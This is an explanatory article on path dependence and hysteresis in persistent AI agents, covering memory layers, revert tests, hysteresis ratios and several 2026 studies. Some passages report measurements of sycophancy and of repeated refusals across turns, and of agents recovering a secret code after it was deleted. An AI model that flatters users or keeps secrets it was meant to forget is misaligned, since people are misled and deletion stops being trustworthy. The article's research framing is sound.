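# Path dependence and hysteresis in long-running AI agents

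## What are path dependence and hysteresis, and where does an AI agent keep its past?

An outcome is path dependent when it depends on the order or history of earlier events, not only on present conditions. Hysteresis is a change in behaviour that remains after the condition that caused it is reversed. Physicists have studied hysteresis in magnets, and economists have studied path dependence in technologies and institutions. Both ideas also apply to AI agents, which are language models that act through tools in a loop run by surrounding software. Some agents work for days or return to one project over many sessions, and they carry conversation history, notes and files from task to task. A workaround recorded there can still affect an agent's work days later, after the original problem has gone.

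### An urn and a thermostat

Probability theorists illustrate path dependence with an urn named after George Pólya. The urn starts with one maroon ball and one brown ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random, returns it, and adds another of the same colour. The chance of drawing maroon is 1/2 at first. If maroon comes up, the urn holds two maroon balls and one brown, so the chance rises to 2/3. It rises to 3/4 after a second maroon and 4/5 after a third. If the first three draws had been brown instead, the chance of maroon would be 1/5 under the same rules. The proportions settle down as the urn fills, but Page (2006) points out in *Path Dependence* that they can settle at any value, so one urn might end up 80% maroon and another 63%.

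The order of the draws does not matter here. The probability of drawing three maroons and then a brown is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5 = 1/20. The probability of drawing a brown and then three maroons is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5, also 1/20. Both sequences leave four maroon balls and two brown, so the odds for the next draw are the same. Page jokingly calls this property "phat dependence" and reserves "path dependence" for processes in which order can matter too. In common usage, "path dependence" covers both, and agents can show both. Order matters, for example, when an agent has to back up a file and delete it. An agent that deletes the file before reading the instruction to back it up ends in a different state from one that reads the instruction first.

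The influence of the past can also fade. If each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour, an early run of maroon makes brown more likely, and the urn moves back towards an even split. The long-run proportion is therefore the same whatever the early draws were, even though each draw depends on the ones before it. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, uses this contrast to define path-dependent processes as those "unable to shake free of their history". For an agent, the equivalent question is whether a detour changes only the next few steps or also the finished work.

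A thermostat shows hysteresis if it switches the heating on when the room falls to 19 degrees and off when the room reaches 21. At 20 degrees, the heating is off if the room has cooled from 22 and on if it has warmed from 18, so the temperature alone doesn't determine whether the heating is on. Suppose the room is at 20 with the heating off, and an open window lets the temperature drop to 18. The heating comes on, and after the window is closed it stays on past 20 until the room reaches 21. All the history that matters is in the position of one switch. Engineers build in the gap between the two thresholds because a thermostat with only one would keep switching on and off.

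James Alfred Ewing coined the word hysteresis in the early 1880s, from the Greek for lagging behind, to describe magnetic materials. Iron magnetized by a magnetic field keeps some of its magnetization after the field has gone, and removing it takes heat or a field in the opposite direction. Paul David and W. Brian Arthur established path dependence in economics through their work in the 1980s on how technologies spread. Puffert's encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway track. George Stephenson built early railways with rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because he knew that gauge from coal tramways near Newcastle. Engineers have usually favoured a wider gauge, yet more than half of the world's railway routes use Stephenson's today.

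### Lock-in, drift and useful memory

Lock-in is a state that tends to reinforce itself and that a system leaves rarely or only with difficulty. Puffert's numerical version of Arthur's model of competing technologies shows how it can arise. Some people prefer technique A and others B. Each new adopter gets a payoff of 10 from the preferred technique and 8 from the other, and every ten earlier adoptions of a technique add 1 to everyone's payoff from it. A lead of more than 20 adoptions therefore outweighs personal taste. For example, once A has 80 adopters and B has fewer than 60, even people who prefer B get a higher payoff from A, so B gains no more adopters.

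The thermostat has hysteresis without lock-in, because the heating warms the room towards the temperature that turns the heating off. Path dependence does not imply lock-in either. David notes in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* that path-dependent models differ in how predictable they are and in whether they lock in. Lock-in is also not always a mistake. David's best-known example was the QWERTY keyboard, but the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that the rival Dvorak layout is at most 2 to 6 percent more efficient, too little to repay the cost of retraining typists.

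Drift is movement of an agent's behaviour away from its starting point, whether or not anyone can reverse it. A support agent has drifted, for example, if its replies get shorter during a rush of curt messages. This drift shows hysteresis only if the replies stay short after customers go back to writing longer messages.

Useful memory is harder to separate from hysteresis, because both rely on the same records. Suppose an agent learned last week that a customer has a nut allergy, and it still leaves nuts off the order. Its behaviour has changed permanently, but so far the reason still holds. If the customer explains that the allergy was a misdiagnosis and the agent goes on leaving nuts out, that is hysteresis. Hysteresis is not necessarily bad, though. An agent that starts making backups after a disk failure, and keeps making them once it has a new disk, also shows hysteresis, and most owners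 would be glad of it.

### How a persistent agent works

The language model at the centre of an agent keeps nothing from one call to the next. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2026) describes it as "stateless at inference", that is, when producing a response. The model's weights, the numbers that training sets, normally stay fixed while the model is in use. Each response depends on those weights, some randomness, and the context, which is all the text the model receives for that response. The context includes the system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation), the history so far, tool results and any notes fetched from storage. The harness, the software around the model, assembles the context afresh for each response.

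*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI. The harness sends the model its instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and the user's message. The model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as one that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt again. This loop may run hundreds of times before the model produces an answer. When the user writes again, the harness resends the earlier messages and tool calls along with the new message, which is usually why an agent seems to remember the start of a conversation. OpenAI also lets a request refer to an earlier response on its servers instead of resending everything, but Codex does not use this option, partly to keep requests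 "fully stateless".

That re-sent history changes what the model does. In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by examples or history in its context, with no change to its weights. For instance, after ten answers in French, the eleventh is likely to be in French too.

A session is one continuous conversation history, which may contain many tasks. Because a new session starts with an empty history, it "begins with no memory of what came before," as Anthropic engineers put it in VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem*. Anything an agent carries from one session to the next has to come from storage. For this reason, the survey *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines persistence by retained state rather than running time. It counts an agent that runs once a day and reads its notes as always-on, but excludes one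 that runs nonstop and wipes everything between requests.

### Where the past can survive

An agent's past can survive in six places:

- the conversation history, which the harness resends at each call
- compaction summaries, which replace older history with a shorter version when the context grows too long
- stored memory, meaning notes, records, user profiles or reusable scripts that sit outside the context until a later session loads them
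- files and scripts in the agent's workspace, including its settings and sometimes its own instructions
- the outside world, where sent messages, purchases and scheduled jobs go on having effects
- the weights, if someone trains the model further on the agent's experience

Ding and colleagues add less obvious items under these headings, such as access permissions, login credentials and lists of open commitments. The harness's code can hold history too. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as its context filled up, so engineers added context resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 did not have this problem, so the resets still in the harness had become "dead weight".

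A stateless model's behaviour can be written as p(y | x, θ), the probability of each possible response y given the context x and the weights θ, with no separate term for history. Suppose an agent starts with context x₀, goes through a week of trouble, and then receives exactly x₀ again. With the same weights and sampling settings, its response probabilities are p(y | x₀, θ), just as they were on the first day, though two responses may still differ because the software picks words partly at random. Over a longer task, the inputs include whatever the tools return, so restoring the original distribution of behaviour also requires returning files and outside services to their original condition. If the weights are fixed, any hysteresis therefore comes from something retained in the inputs, such as the context, files or the state of outside services.

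Page observes that any path-dependent process depends only on its present state if that state includes the whole history, but he sets this aside as trivial because the number of possible histories keeps growing. Including the past in the state is more practical for an agent, whose state consists of text, files, settings and weights, much of which an operator can list and copy. If two different pasts leave all of these identical, they lead to the same future behaviour.

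In February 2026 a personal agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, began to refer to Paul as somebody else. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced this to the harness, which sent the description of Paul when a session began but left it out when a session resumed. In a test of the fault, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478 while the conversation history stayed intact. Of the 40 sessions that reproduced the fault, 37 failed, compared with none of the 20 that received the description every time. Putting the description back restored Paul in 10 of 10 sessions, so this change did not outlast its cause. In another test, however, the description's influence did outlast it. When a lively exchange with a human came before the description disappeared, none of 20 sessions treated Paul as a third party. The conversation that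 the description had shaped was still in the context.

Restoring only some of an agent's inputs may not restore its earlier behaviour. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) gave an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini a self-description that favoured quick, decisive answers and let it build up memories under that description. Tallam then restored the original, more cautious description but kept the memories. A second model scored how strongly the answers showed the decisive style. The score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 under the edited description and 5.4 after the original was restored, so about two-thirds of the shift remained. Tallam calls this share the hysteresis ratio. The experiment used only five test tasks. The agent had started with the original description and no memories, so deleting the memories as well would have recreated the starting condition exactly.

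Perrier and Bennett distinguish information that is only stored from information that is active, meaning present in a form that can affect the next response. A note that the harness has not loaded does not affect the current answer, so an agent may look fully recovered until a later task brings the note back into its context.

### One agent's week

An agent might run the box office of a small theatre. It would answer emails, take bookings through a card-payment service and keep the seating plan up to date.

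On Monday the payment service goes down. The manager tells the agent to enter bookings in a spreadsheet and let people pay at the door until the service is back. By evening the conversation history contains that instruction and thirty bookings made that way, and the harness resends the whole history with every call to the model.

On Tuesday the history grows too long and the harness compacts it. The summary records that bookings go in the spreadsheet and that customers pay at the door, but it omits the outage. Anthropic warns that compaction can lose details this way because it is hard to tell which ones later steps will need, and that the full messages can be recovered only if the system has stored them elsewhere. An operator may not even be able to read what survived. Bolin explains that the compacted history in Codex includes an encrypted item.

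The agent saves a note about the booking procedure before the session ends, and on Wednesday a new session begins. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation describes how Claude models retrieve such notes from a folder that persists between sessions. The system prompt instructs the model to view the folder before doing anything else, and the model then opens the relevant files with tool calls. The theatre's agent reads its note and keeps using the spreadsheet, which is still appropriate because the payment service is still down.

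On Thursday the agent writes a script that copies emailed bookings into the spreadsheet and schedules it to run every night. It also writes to the theatre's 400 subscribers, asking them to book by email and pay at the door.

The payment service comes back on Friday morning and the manager withdraws Monday's instruction. Any further use of the spreadsheet routine is hysteresis, because the reason for it is gone. The manager opens a new session, which clears the old history and summary, but the agent reads its note and returns to the spreadsheet. On Saturday the manager deletes the note. The script still runs that night, and in the next session the agent finds new rows in the spreadsheet and continues the pattern. On Sunday the manager removes the script and the rows, but subscribers who expect to pay at the door keep sending emails. Restoring the theatre's computers cannot unsend Thursday's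 message, though a second message might correct it.

Suppose the theatre's software supplier had also trained the model on the week's transcripts. Clearing every note, file and email would no longer guarantee the old behaviour, because the training would have changed θ. Tallam contrasts this with editing an agent's self-description, which changes only the instruction: "A change to weights alters the interpreter of the instruction." To undo the training, the supplier would need a saved copy of the earlier weights. Switching to a different model would remove the effects of that training but leave the theatre's note and script in place. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) points out that external memory can pass from one model to another, although the new model may use the same information differently.

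## How can lingering influence be measured?

The theatre's manager noticed each lingering effect of the outage only when the agent went back to the spreadsheet. In a revert test, the tester deliberately checks for such effects by applying a condition to an agent, removing it, and comparing the agent's behaviour with that of a control agent that never had the condition. The condition might be an edited instruction, a hostile user or a temporary change of goal.

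### The revert test and the hysteresis ratio

A full test needs four groups, or arms:

- never treated: the agent works without the condition
- treated: the condition is still in force during the test
- treated, then reverted: the tester withdraws the condition but keeps everything the agent has accumulated
- reverted with memory cleared: the tester withdraws the condition and also deletes the accumulated memory

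In the theatre, the test would compare four agents: one that never had an outage, one in the middle of an outage, one whose payment service has come back, and one whose service has come back and whose note the manager has deleted. If the agent in the outage behaves like the one that never had an outage, the outage had no effect to recover from. If the agent whose service has come back still behaves differently from the one that never had an outage, the outage has had a lasting effect. If deleting the note removes that difference, the note was causing it. If the difference remains, something else is causing it, perhaps a nightly script.

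The untreated agent should have done about as much ordinary work as the treated one, because otherwise the test can't separate the effect of an outage from the effect of having any history at all. It also helps to question copies of a session, so that the questions don't become part of the history under study.

The hysteresis ratio turns the comparison into a number:

H = (reverted − never treated) / (treated − never treated)

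A ratio of 0 means full recovery and 1 means none. It can rise above 1 if behaviour moves further from its starting point after the condition ends, or fall below 0 if behaviour overshoots that point on its way back. The ratio is unreliable when the condition had little effect. If the condition moved a score by only 0.1, an error of 0.1 in the reverted score would change the ratio by 1.

### Restoring a self-description

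In Tallam's experiment on GPT-4.1 mini, about two-thirds of a shift in style survived. The experiment had never-treated, treated and reverted arms, and a fourth arm with the edited self-description but no memories. The original description told the agent to ask clarifying questions and be open about what it did not know. The edited one told it to take "the shortest path to a useful recommendation" and keep caveats to a minimum.

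While the edited description was in effect, the agent received five messages from a user who wanted speed. In one, the user said their team rewarded people who moved quickly. In another, the user asked the agent to lead with what to do, not with caveats. The harness determined whether each exchange was stored.

The five test tasks required advice based on limited information: a security patch that might break a customer's system, an odd payment just below the review limit, a possible data breach, a contract with a vague clause, and a barely tested software fix. GPT-4.1 scored every answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities.

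| Condition | Bias to action | Thoroughness | Awareness of uncertainty | Decisive style | Match with current description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memory | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memory | 6.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, with memory | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memory kept | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.6 |

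For decisive style, the ratio is (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 3.4 / 5.0 = 0.68. The same calculation gives 0.65 for bias to action and 0.94 for both thoroughness and awareness of uncertainty, so the share that survived depends on the quality measured. The last column shows that the agent's answers no longer fitted its cautious description after that description was restored.

The edited description may not have caused this. GPT-4.1 could see the agent's current description while scoring, which may have influenced the scores. More importantly, the memories contained a user's explicit requests for speed, which were never withdrawn, so an agent that keeps giving quick answers may simply be remembering what its user still wants. Tallam did not test an agent that received the same five messages under the original description. If that agent had also scored 5.4, it would have indicated that the temporary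 edit contributed nothing.

### A pilot with two more models

In April 2026 Tallam ran a pilot on GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model answered ten tasks under four conditions, with three random seeds, for a total of 240 answers. The conditions were the same as before, but the self-descriptions were only two sentences long. The tasks were again ambiguous decisions about security and operations. For the memory, Tallam inserted 50 short technical questions and answers unrelated to these tasks.

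A program, rather than a model acting as judge, measured how far each answer was from the control's answer to the same task with the same seed. It used two measures. Edit distance is the number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. Embedding distance compares lists of numbers that another model produces to represent each text's meaning. Tallam compared the control with itself, so the control's distance was 0 and the hysteresis ratio simplified to the reverted answer's distance divided by the treated answer's distance.

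| Model and condition | Embedding distance | Edit distance | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, control | 0 | 0 | 1,580 |
| GPT-4o mini, edited description only | 0.153 | 0.774 | 508 |
| GPT-4o mini, edited description and memory | 0.196 | 0.829 | 318 |
| GPT-4o mini, reverted | 0.149 | 0.759 | 575 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, control | 0 | 0 | 1,726 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, edited description only | 0.130 | 0.732 | 1,530 |
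| Claude Haiku 4.5, edited description and memory | 0.184 | 0.754 | 818 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reverted | 0.145 | 0.717 | 1,143 |

The average ratio by embedding distance was 0.78 for GPT-4o mini and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 4.5. By edit distance it was 0.92 and 0.95. Tallam had decided two days earlier to count the pilot as a success if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval exceeded 0.30 in both models on at least one measure. The lowest of the four bounds was 0.72, so both models met the threshold on both measures.

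These high ratios are weak evidence of hysteresis, as Tallam largely acknowledges. Almost any change of context changes the text of an answer. On GPT-4o mini, two contexts that share neither a description nor a memory moved answers by similar amounts, 0.153 for the edited description alone and 0.149 for the original description with 50 unrelated questions and answers. A distance measures the size of a change but not its direction, so the ratio can be high even if no trace of the decisive style remains.

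A more fundamental problem with the design is that the 50 items were the same whichever description the agent had, and the agent wrote none of them. After the revert, the context held the original description and the fixed items. An agent that had never had the edited description, but had the same items in memory, would have received the same input. The pilot can therefore show that the items affect answers, but not that the edit had a lasting effect.

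Length distorts the edit distances too. Turning a 575-character answer into a 1,580-character one takes at least 1,005 insertions, so the distance is at least 1,005 / 1,580 = 0.64 even if the wording otherwise matches. The measured average was 0.76. Short answers in the memory may have encouraged short answers to the tasks. Tallam gives more weight to embedding distance because it is less sensitive to length.

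Comparing a control run with itself hides the ordinary variation between runs. Even at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model always choose the most likely next word, output is "not, strictly speaking, deterministic", according to the multilingual benchmark *M-GATE* (2026). Small differences can then build up over many steps. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) fed GPT-4o mini its own output for 30 steps and sorted the endings into groups of similar text. Two untouched runs from the same prompt ended in different groups about 35% of the time. When Kaplanski inserted 400 tokens (roughly 300 words) into one of the runs, the figure rose to about 67%, so only the extra 32 percentage points count as an effect of the insertion.

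### What clearing the memory can prove

Neither of Tallam's experiments had an arm that both restored the description and cleared the memory. Such an arm would have had exactly the same input as the control, so any difference between their answers would have been sampling noise.

Tallam makes this point about a planned follow-up with 2,700 answers, which includes the missing arm. The follow-up will divide the reverted agent's distance by the cleared agent's distance, but the cleared agent's distance will be at or near zero, so the ratio will be large or undefined whenever the memory changes the answers at all. Another planned arm, with irrelevant filler of the same length as the memory, should be more useful because it can separate the effect of particular memories from the effect of extra text. An agent that built up its memories under the original description would be an even better comparison.

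Clearing stored information is a useful test for lingering influence when some of it may have escaped deletion. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a made-up secret code, had the harness summarize its records, and then deleted the record containing the code. A matched agent went through the same steps with a neutral message in place of the code. When asked directly for the code, agents running on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave it in 136 of 200 cases, and the matched agents gave it in none of 200. Deleting every summary built from the deleted record and rebuilding it from the remaining records reduced recovery of the code to zero.

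The summary in this test copied the records word for word, so the experimenters knew where the surviving copy was. In a harder version, no complete copy of the code survived, but the memory held three parts of it in separate records and a rule for joining them. Agents running on three models still rebuilt the code in 62% to 99% of cases.

The 136 cases are 68% of 200, but this is not a hysteresis ratio because Saleh and colleagues had no arm that kept the original record. They therefore did not measure how often the agent would have given the code without any deletion. Their untreated arm does show that the answers came from the exposure and not from guessing. Tallam's pilot could not establish the same for the edited description.

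Scoring can also hide lingering influence. When Saleh and colleagues asked for answers in a format that their scoring program did not read, Mistral and Phi-3 models officially scored zero. But in one set of 104 cases per model, Mistral's raw replies contained the secret 77 times and Phi-3's contained it 78 times.

### Five layers and late intervention

Tallam built the experiments around a framework that divides what can change in an agent into five layers:

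1. pretraining, which produces the model's basic abilities
2. alignment training, which shapes its defaults and refusals
3. the self-description
4. memory
5. changes to the weights after the agent is in use

An owner can quickly read and restore a self-description. The owner can also read memories, but it is harder to tell how much each one will affect later answers. Changes to weights are the hardest to inspect.

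Tallam estimates how hard a layer is to govern with the formula g = μc(1 − r) / (o + ε), where μ is how often the layer changes, c is how strongly it affects behaviour, r is how easily someone can reverse it, o is how easily someone can observe it, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The scores are 0.02 for the self-description, 0.61 for memory and 0.90 for weights. Tallam chose the inputs by judgement, so the scores illustrate the argument but do not test it.

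The layers also affect one another. A new self-description can change what an agent stores, and the stored records can later become training data. Tallam argues that the longer an owner waits to restore the original description, therefore, the less the restoration undoes. Checking the description once a month may be too late if the agent writes memories every hour.

The idea is plausible, but Tallam's evidence covers only one moment of intervention. If the owner restores the description before the agent has stored anything, the input matches the control's and the ratio is 0 by construction. The GPT-4.1 mini experiment adds one later point, 0.68, which is subject to the doubts already described. Restoring the description after 1, 10 and 100 stored exchanges would test directly whether the ratio rises. The ratio might also fall again if newer memories displace the old ones.

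### Loop area

A revert test compares behaviour with a condition on and off. If the condition can vary by degrees, a tester can raise it in steps and then lower it through the same steps without resetting the agent. If behaviour depends only on the present condition, it will be the same at each step in both directions. Otherwise, plotting behaviour against the condition produces a loop, and the area inside it measures how far apart the rising and falling paths are.

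If heating counts as 1 when on and 0 when off, the thermostat's warming and cooling paths are 1 apart across the 2 degrees between its thresholds. The area of the loop between them is therefore 2. This number depends on the units, so areas from different experiments are comparable only if they use the same scales.

Wu and Huang (2026), in *CrystalMem*, measured a hysteresis loop in agents running on Qwen2.5-7B. They gradually cut the space for stored memory from 100% to 25% and then restored it, testing the agents' performance at each step. With the full space restored, four existing memory methods recovered only 71% to 89% of the original performance, because restoring space does not restore deleted records. Their loop areas, adjusted for starting performance and the size of the cut, ranged from 0.086 to 0.207. Wu and Huang's own method, which keeps compact remnants from which it can rebuild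 records, recovered 98% of the original performance, with a loop area of 0.010.

A large loop area can also come from a rule that the experimenter wrote. Subaharan (2026), in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, added an emotional state to a conversational agent running on a 7-billion-parameter model. The state consisted of three numbers outside the model: valence (how positive the mood is), arousal and dominance. After each turn, a program that scores words for sentiment produced a reading, two equations updated the state, and the harness described the new state in the model's next prompt:

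uₜ₊₁ = μuₜ + (1 − μ)(âₜ − aₜ)

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + uₜ₊₁

Here a is the state, â the latest reading, u the speed of the state's change, and μ its inertia. Suppose valence is −0.8 and falling by 0.3 a turn when a friendly message produces a reading of +1. With μ = 0.95, the new speed is 0.95 × (−0.3) + 0.05 × 1.8 = −0.195, so valence keeps falling, to −0.995. With μ = 0.8, the new speed is +0.12 and valence rises to −0.68.

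Subaharan ran a fixed 25-turn conversation, which turned hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14, five times with each of four versions of the agent. The area between the fall and recovery of valence was 0 with no stored state, 4.36 with μ = 0, 6.85 with μ = 0.8 and 21.19 with μ = 0.95. Valence became positive again at about turn 14 in every run with μ = 0 or 0.8, but had not done so by the end of any run with μ = 0.95.

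The experiment shows that a designer can give an agent a slow-changing mood, but not that language models have such inertia by themselves, because the equations built the hysteresis in. Subaharan also calculated the area over turns of the conversation, not over levels of hostility, so a delay alone can produce a nonzero area. With μ = 0, the equations reduce to aₜ₊₁ = âₜ, so the state copies the previous turn's reading, and the area was still 4.36. In *When Regulation Has Memory*, Ziegler (2026) raised and lowered the condition itself without a reset, but used a numerical agent with no language model, and the loop again came from the author's equations.

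The word "hysteresis" can have nearly opposite meanings in this literature. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes an index on which high hysteresis indicates stability, because the agent resists being pushed away from its instructions. A high hysteresis ratio, by contrast, means the agent has moved and failed to come back.

### A checklist for any claimed case

1. Was the cause removed, and did anything else change? A withdrawn instruction may live on as a user's request in memory, as in Tallam's experiment. The arms should also be identical in every other respect. In *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference* (2026), memory seemed to raise scores by 37 percentage points on one comparison, but the researchers had fixed a fault in reading the answers in only one arm. With the same fix in both, the gain was 1 point.

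2. What did the agent retain, and did it reach the model? The tester should check all six places where an agent's past can survive, and whether the harness loaded what it stored. The same paper describes earlier tests in which the system wrote memories that nothing ever read, so the arms "with" and "without" memory both ran without it.

3. Does the content or order of the history matter, or only its presence? Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RoutePrism*, fed the same records to a memory system in opposite orders. The system kept the last record to arrive in each group of similar ones, so the order decided which evidence survived. In 33 cases where the needed record had dropped out, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 21% of questions correctly. Putting the record back raised this to 88%, while an irrelevant record of equal length gave 28%, so content mattered. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found no such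 clear difference in models that control robots: swapping in a memory with a different fact had no clear extra effect over swapping in one with the same fact.

4. Does the effect fade? One test straight after the revert cannot separate a short delay from a lasting change, so the tester should keep measuring. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, replayed the same actions with and without an earlier exchange in which the agent had written a plan. In Llama-3.1-70B, the difference in the model's internal activity fell from 0.453 at the next action to 0.110 at the one after. In Qwen3-32B it grew over the course of the task. How much history the harness keeps matters too. In Kaplanski's loops, 400 tokens of inserted text pushed about 36% of runs out of their original group until the end when the harness kept only the last 12,000 characters, and about half when it kept everything.

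## Why does earlier text keep steering a model within one conversation?

The harness resends the history with every call, which gives the model both facts and a pattern to continue. An agent may therefore keep following a routine after the reason for it is gone.

### Examples as evidence

In-context learning can be modelled as a gradual accumulation of evidence about which pattern the model should continue. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, write this as Bayes' rule. Let c be a pattern of behaviour, such as answering as a ruthless character would, and let c′ be any other behaviour. After the model has read context x, the odds of c against c′ are, in logarithms:

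log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The first term on the right is the model's leaning before it reads any examples, and the second is the evidence in the examples. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, +2 to 88% and −2 to 12%.

If every example counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of examples, N. Earlier studies had found slower growth, so Bigelow and colleagues use this form:

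log-odds = b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the initial leaning, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α sets how quickly further examples lose value. With α = 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of N, so doubling it takes four times as many examples.

The probability of the new behaviour follows an S-shaped curve as examples accumulate. With the illustrative values b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, it is 2% with no examples, 12% after 4, 50% after 16, 88% after 36 and 98% after 64. A model's behaviour can therefore appear unaffected by the first few examples and then change over a fairly short stretch.

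Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on three models from 2024: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They showed each model up to 128 questions about whether it would say a given statement, each with the yes-or-no answer that a persona, such as a psychopath or a narcissist, would give. They also used activation steering to push the model's internal activity towards or away from the persona. Steering moved the S-curve sideways, as a change in b would. For Llama-3.1-8B, the equation's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour. The larger Llama-3.1-70B switched after only a few examples. The equation describes averages over many questions, so it is less informative about any single answer.

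All the examples in the persona tests pointed the same way, so the tests do not show how quickly new examples outweigh old ones. The derivation suggests an extension, though, because it counts the examples that fit each pattern. In the theatre, the old pattern is entering bookings in the spreadsheet and the new one is using the card service. With invented values, the log-odds of using the card service for the next booking might be:

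log-odds = 2 + (card bookings − spreadsheet bookings) / √(all bookings)

The 2 means that an agent with no history would use the card service 88% of the time.

| Spreadsheet bookings in the history | Chance that the next booking uses the card service | Card bookings needed to bring the chance to at least 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 3 |
| 30 | 3% | 17 |
| 60 | 0.3% | 40 |

This illustration leaves out the manager's instructions, and a clear message to go back to the card service might outweigh dozens of bookings. Like Pólya's urn, it also ignores order, although recent text often has more influence than older text. Its most important simplification is that someone supplies the card bookings. An agent with a 3% chance of using the card service will mostly add more spreadsheet bookings to its own history. Bigelow and colleagues wrote their examples in advance, but a working agent produces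 many of its own, so following a habit can add examples that make the agent more likely to continue it.

### Switching between two tasks

Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Sticks*, tested conflicting examples directly. They trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on two arithmetic tasks. Each example paired two input numbers, x₁ and x₂, with an output. The output was w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ in the linear task and (w₁x₁² + w₂x₂²)/√3 in the quadratic task. The weights w₁ and w₂ were new in every sequence, so the network had to infer them from the examples.

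A test sequence contained up to 20 linear examples, then up to 20 quadratic ones, and ended with a quadratic question. With no linear examples, the network's error was almost always close to zero after more than two quadratic ones. Adding linear examples at the start raised the error. When few quadratic examples followed, the first few linear ones caused most of the increase.

More quadratic examples reduced the error, but each one helped less than the one before, and the networks needed more of them to overcome a longer run of linear examples. The one exception was that the best-performing network, when given very few quadratic examples, did better if it had first seen a small number of linear ones. Rød and colleagues suspect that the linear examples steered it towards quadratics with smaller weights.

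The order of training mattered too. Rød and colleagues trained networks of the same design on three schedules:

- sequential: only linear tasks in the first half of training and only quadratic tasks in the second
- mixed: only linear tasks in the first half and both kinds in the second
- random: both kinds throughout

The sequential network recovered fastest from a linear run, and the random one recovered least. After a long linear run, extra quadratic examples barely helped the random network. However, the sequential network did much worse when the test went from quadratic to linear. Its quick recovery therefore seems to reflect a bias towards the task it had trained on last, which would correspond to b in the evidence equation. The mixed network is better evidence that training can improve recovery itself, because it performed similarly in both directions and still recovered better than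 the random one after long runs.

None of the networks' training sequences contained a switch, so the networks had no chance to learn that earlier examples could stop applying. Large language models, by contrast, are trained on text that often changes subject. Rød and colleagues therefore present their results as evidence about how interference works, not as an estimate of its size in commercial models.

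### Runs of refusals and mistakes

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) tested whether full-sized language models persist in a behavior, for example whether a model that has just refused a request is more likely to refuse the next one. They ran 100 conversations of 20 turns for each combination of model and question set, using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. A program recorded whether each reply contained a refusal, a hallucination (here, any wrong answer to a factual question) or sycophancy (giving way to the user's stated confidence or self-doubt).

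They modeled each conversation as a two-state Markov chain, a process in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. On SORRY-Bench, a set of mostly unsafe requests, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and answered 67% of the time after an answer. The sum of these two probabilities, called the trace, is 1.57. If the next reply did not depend on the previous one, the trace would be 1.

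The trace was 1.59 on a second set of refusal questions, Do-Not-Answer. It was 1.12 and 1.13 on the two hallucination sets, and 1.14 and 1.33 on the two sycophancy sets.

Subtracting 1 from the trace gives the chain's second eigenvalue, the share of the influence that survives each turn. For SORRY-Bench this is 0.57. Comparing a conversation that has just had a refusal with one that has just had an answer shows how the influence fades:

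| Turns later | Chance of refusal after a refusal | Chance of refusal after an answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 33% | 57 points |
| 2 | 84% | 52% | 32 points |
| 3 | 81% | 63% | 19 points |

After three turns, about 19% of the influence (0.57³) remains, and after ten turns, less than 0.5% remains. Both conversations approach the same refusal rate of 77%, so the influence persists for several turns but isn't permanent. For hallucination, with an eigenvalue of about 0.13, less than 2% of the influence remains after two turns. The actual decay may be slower than this simple chain implies, because Simhi and colleagues found that replies two and three turns back had their own influence.

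The order of the questions could produce figures like these even if history had no effect. Simhi and colleagues placed similar questions next to each other to imitate a conversation with a consistent topic. With questions sorted by topic, a model that could not see the history, but refused every question about weapons and answered every question about diets, would still produce long runs of refusals and answers. Its trace would be close to 2.

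When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions, the trace fell from 1.57 to 1.09 on one refusal set and from 1.59 to 1.04 on the other. They conclude that history has less influence when the conversation jumps between topics. But the traces would also fall if similar questions had been getting similar answers regardless of the conversation's history, so shuffling can't show which explanation is right.

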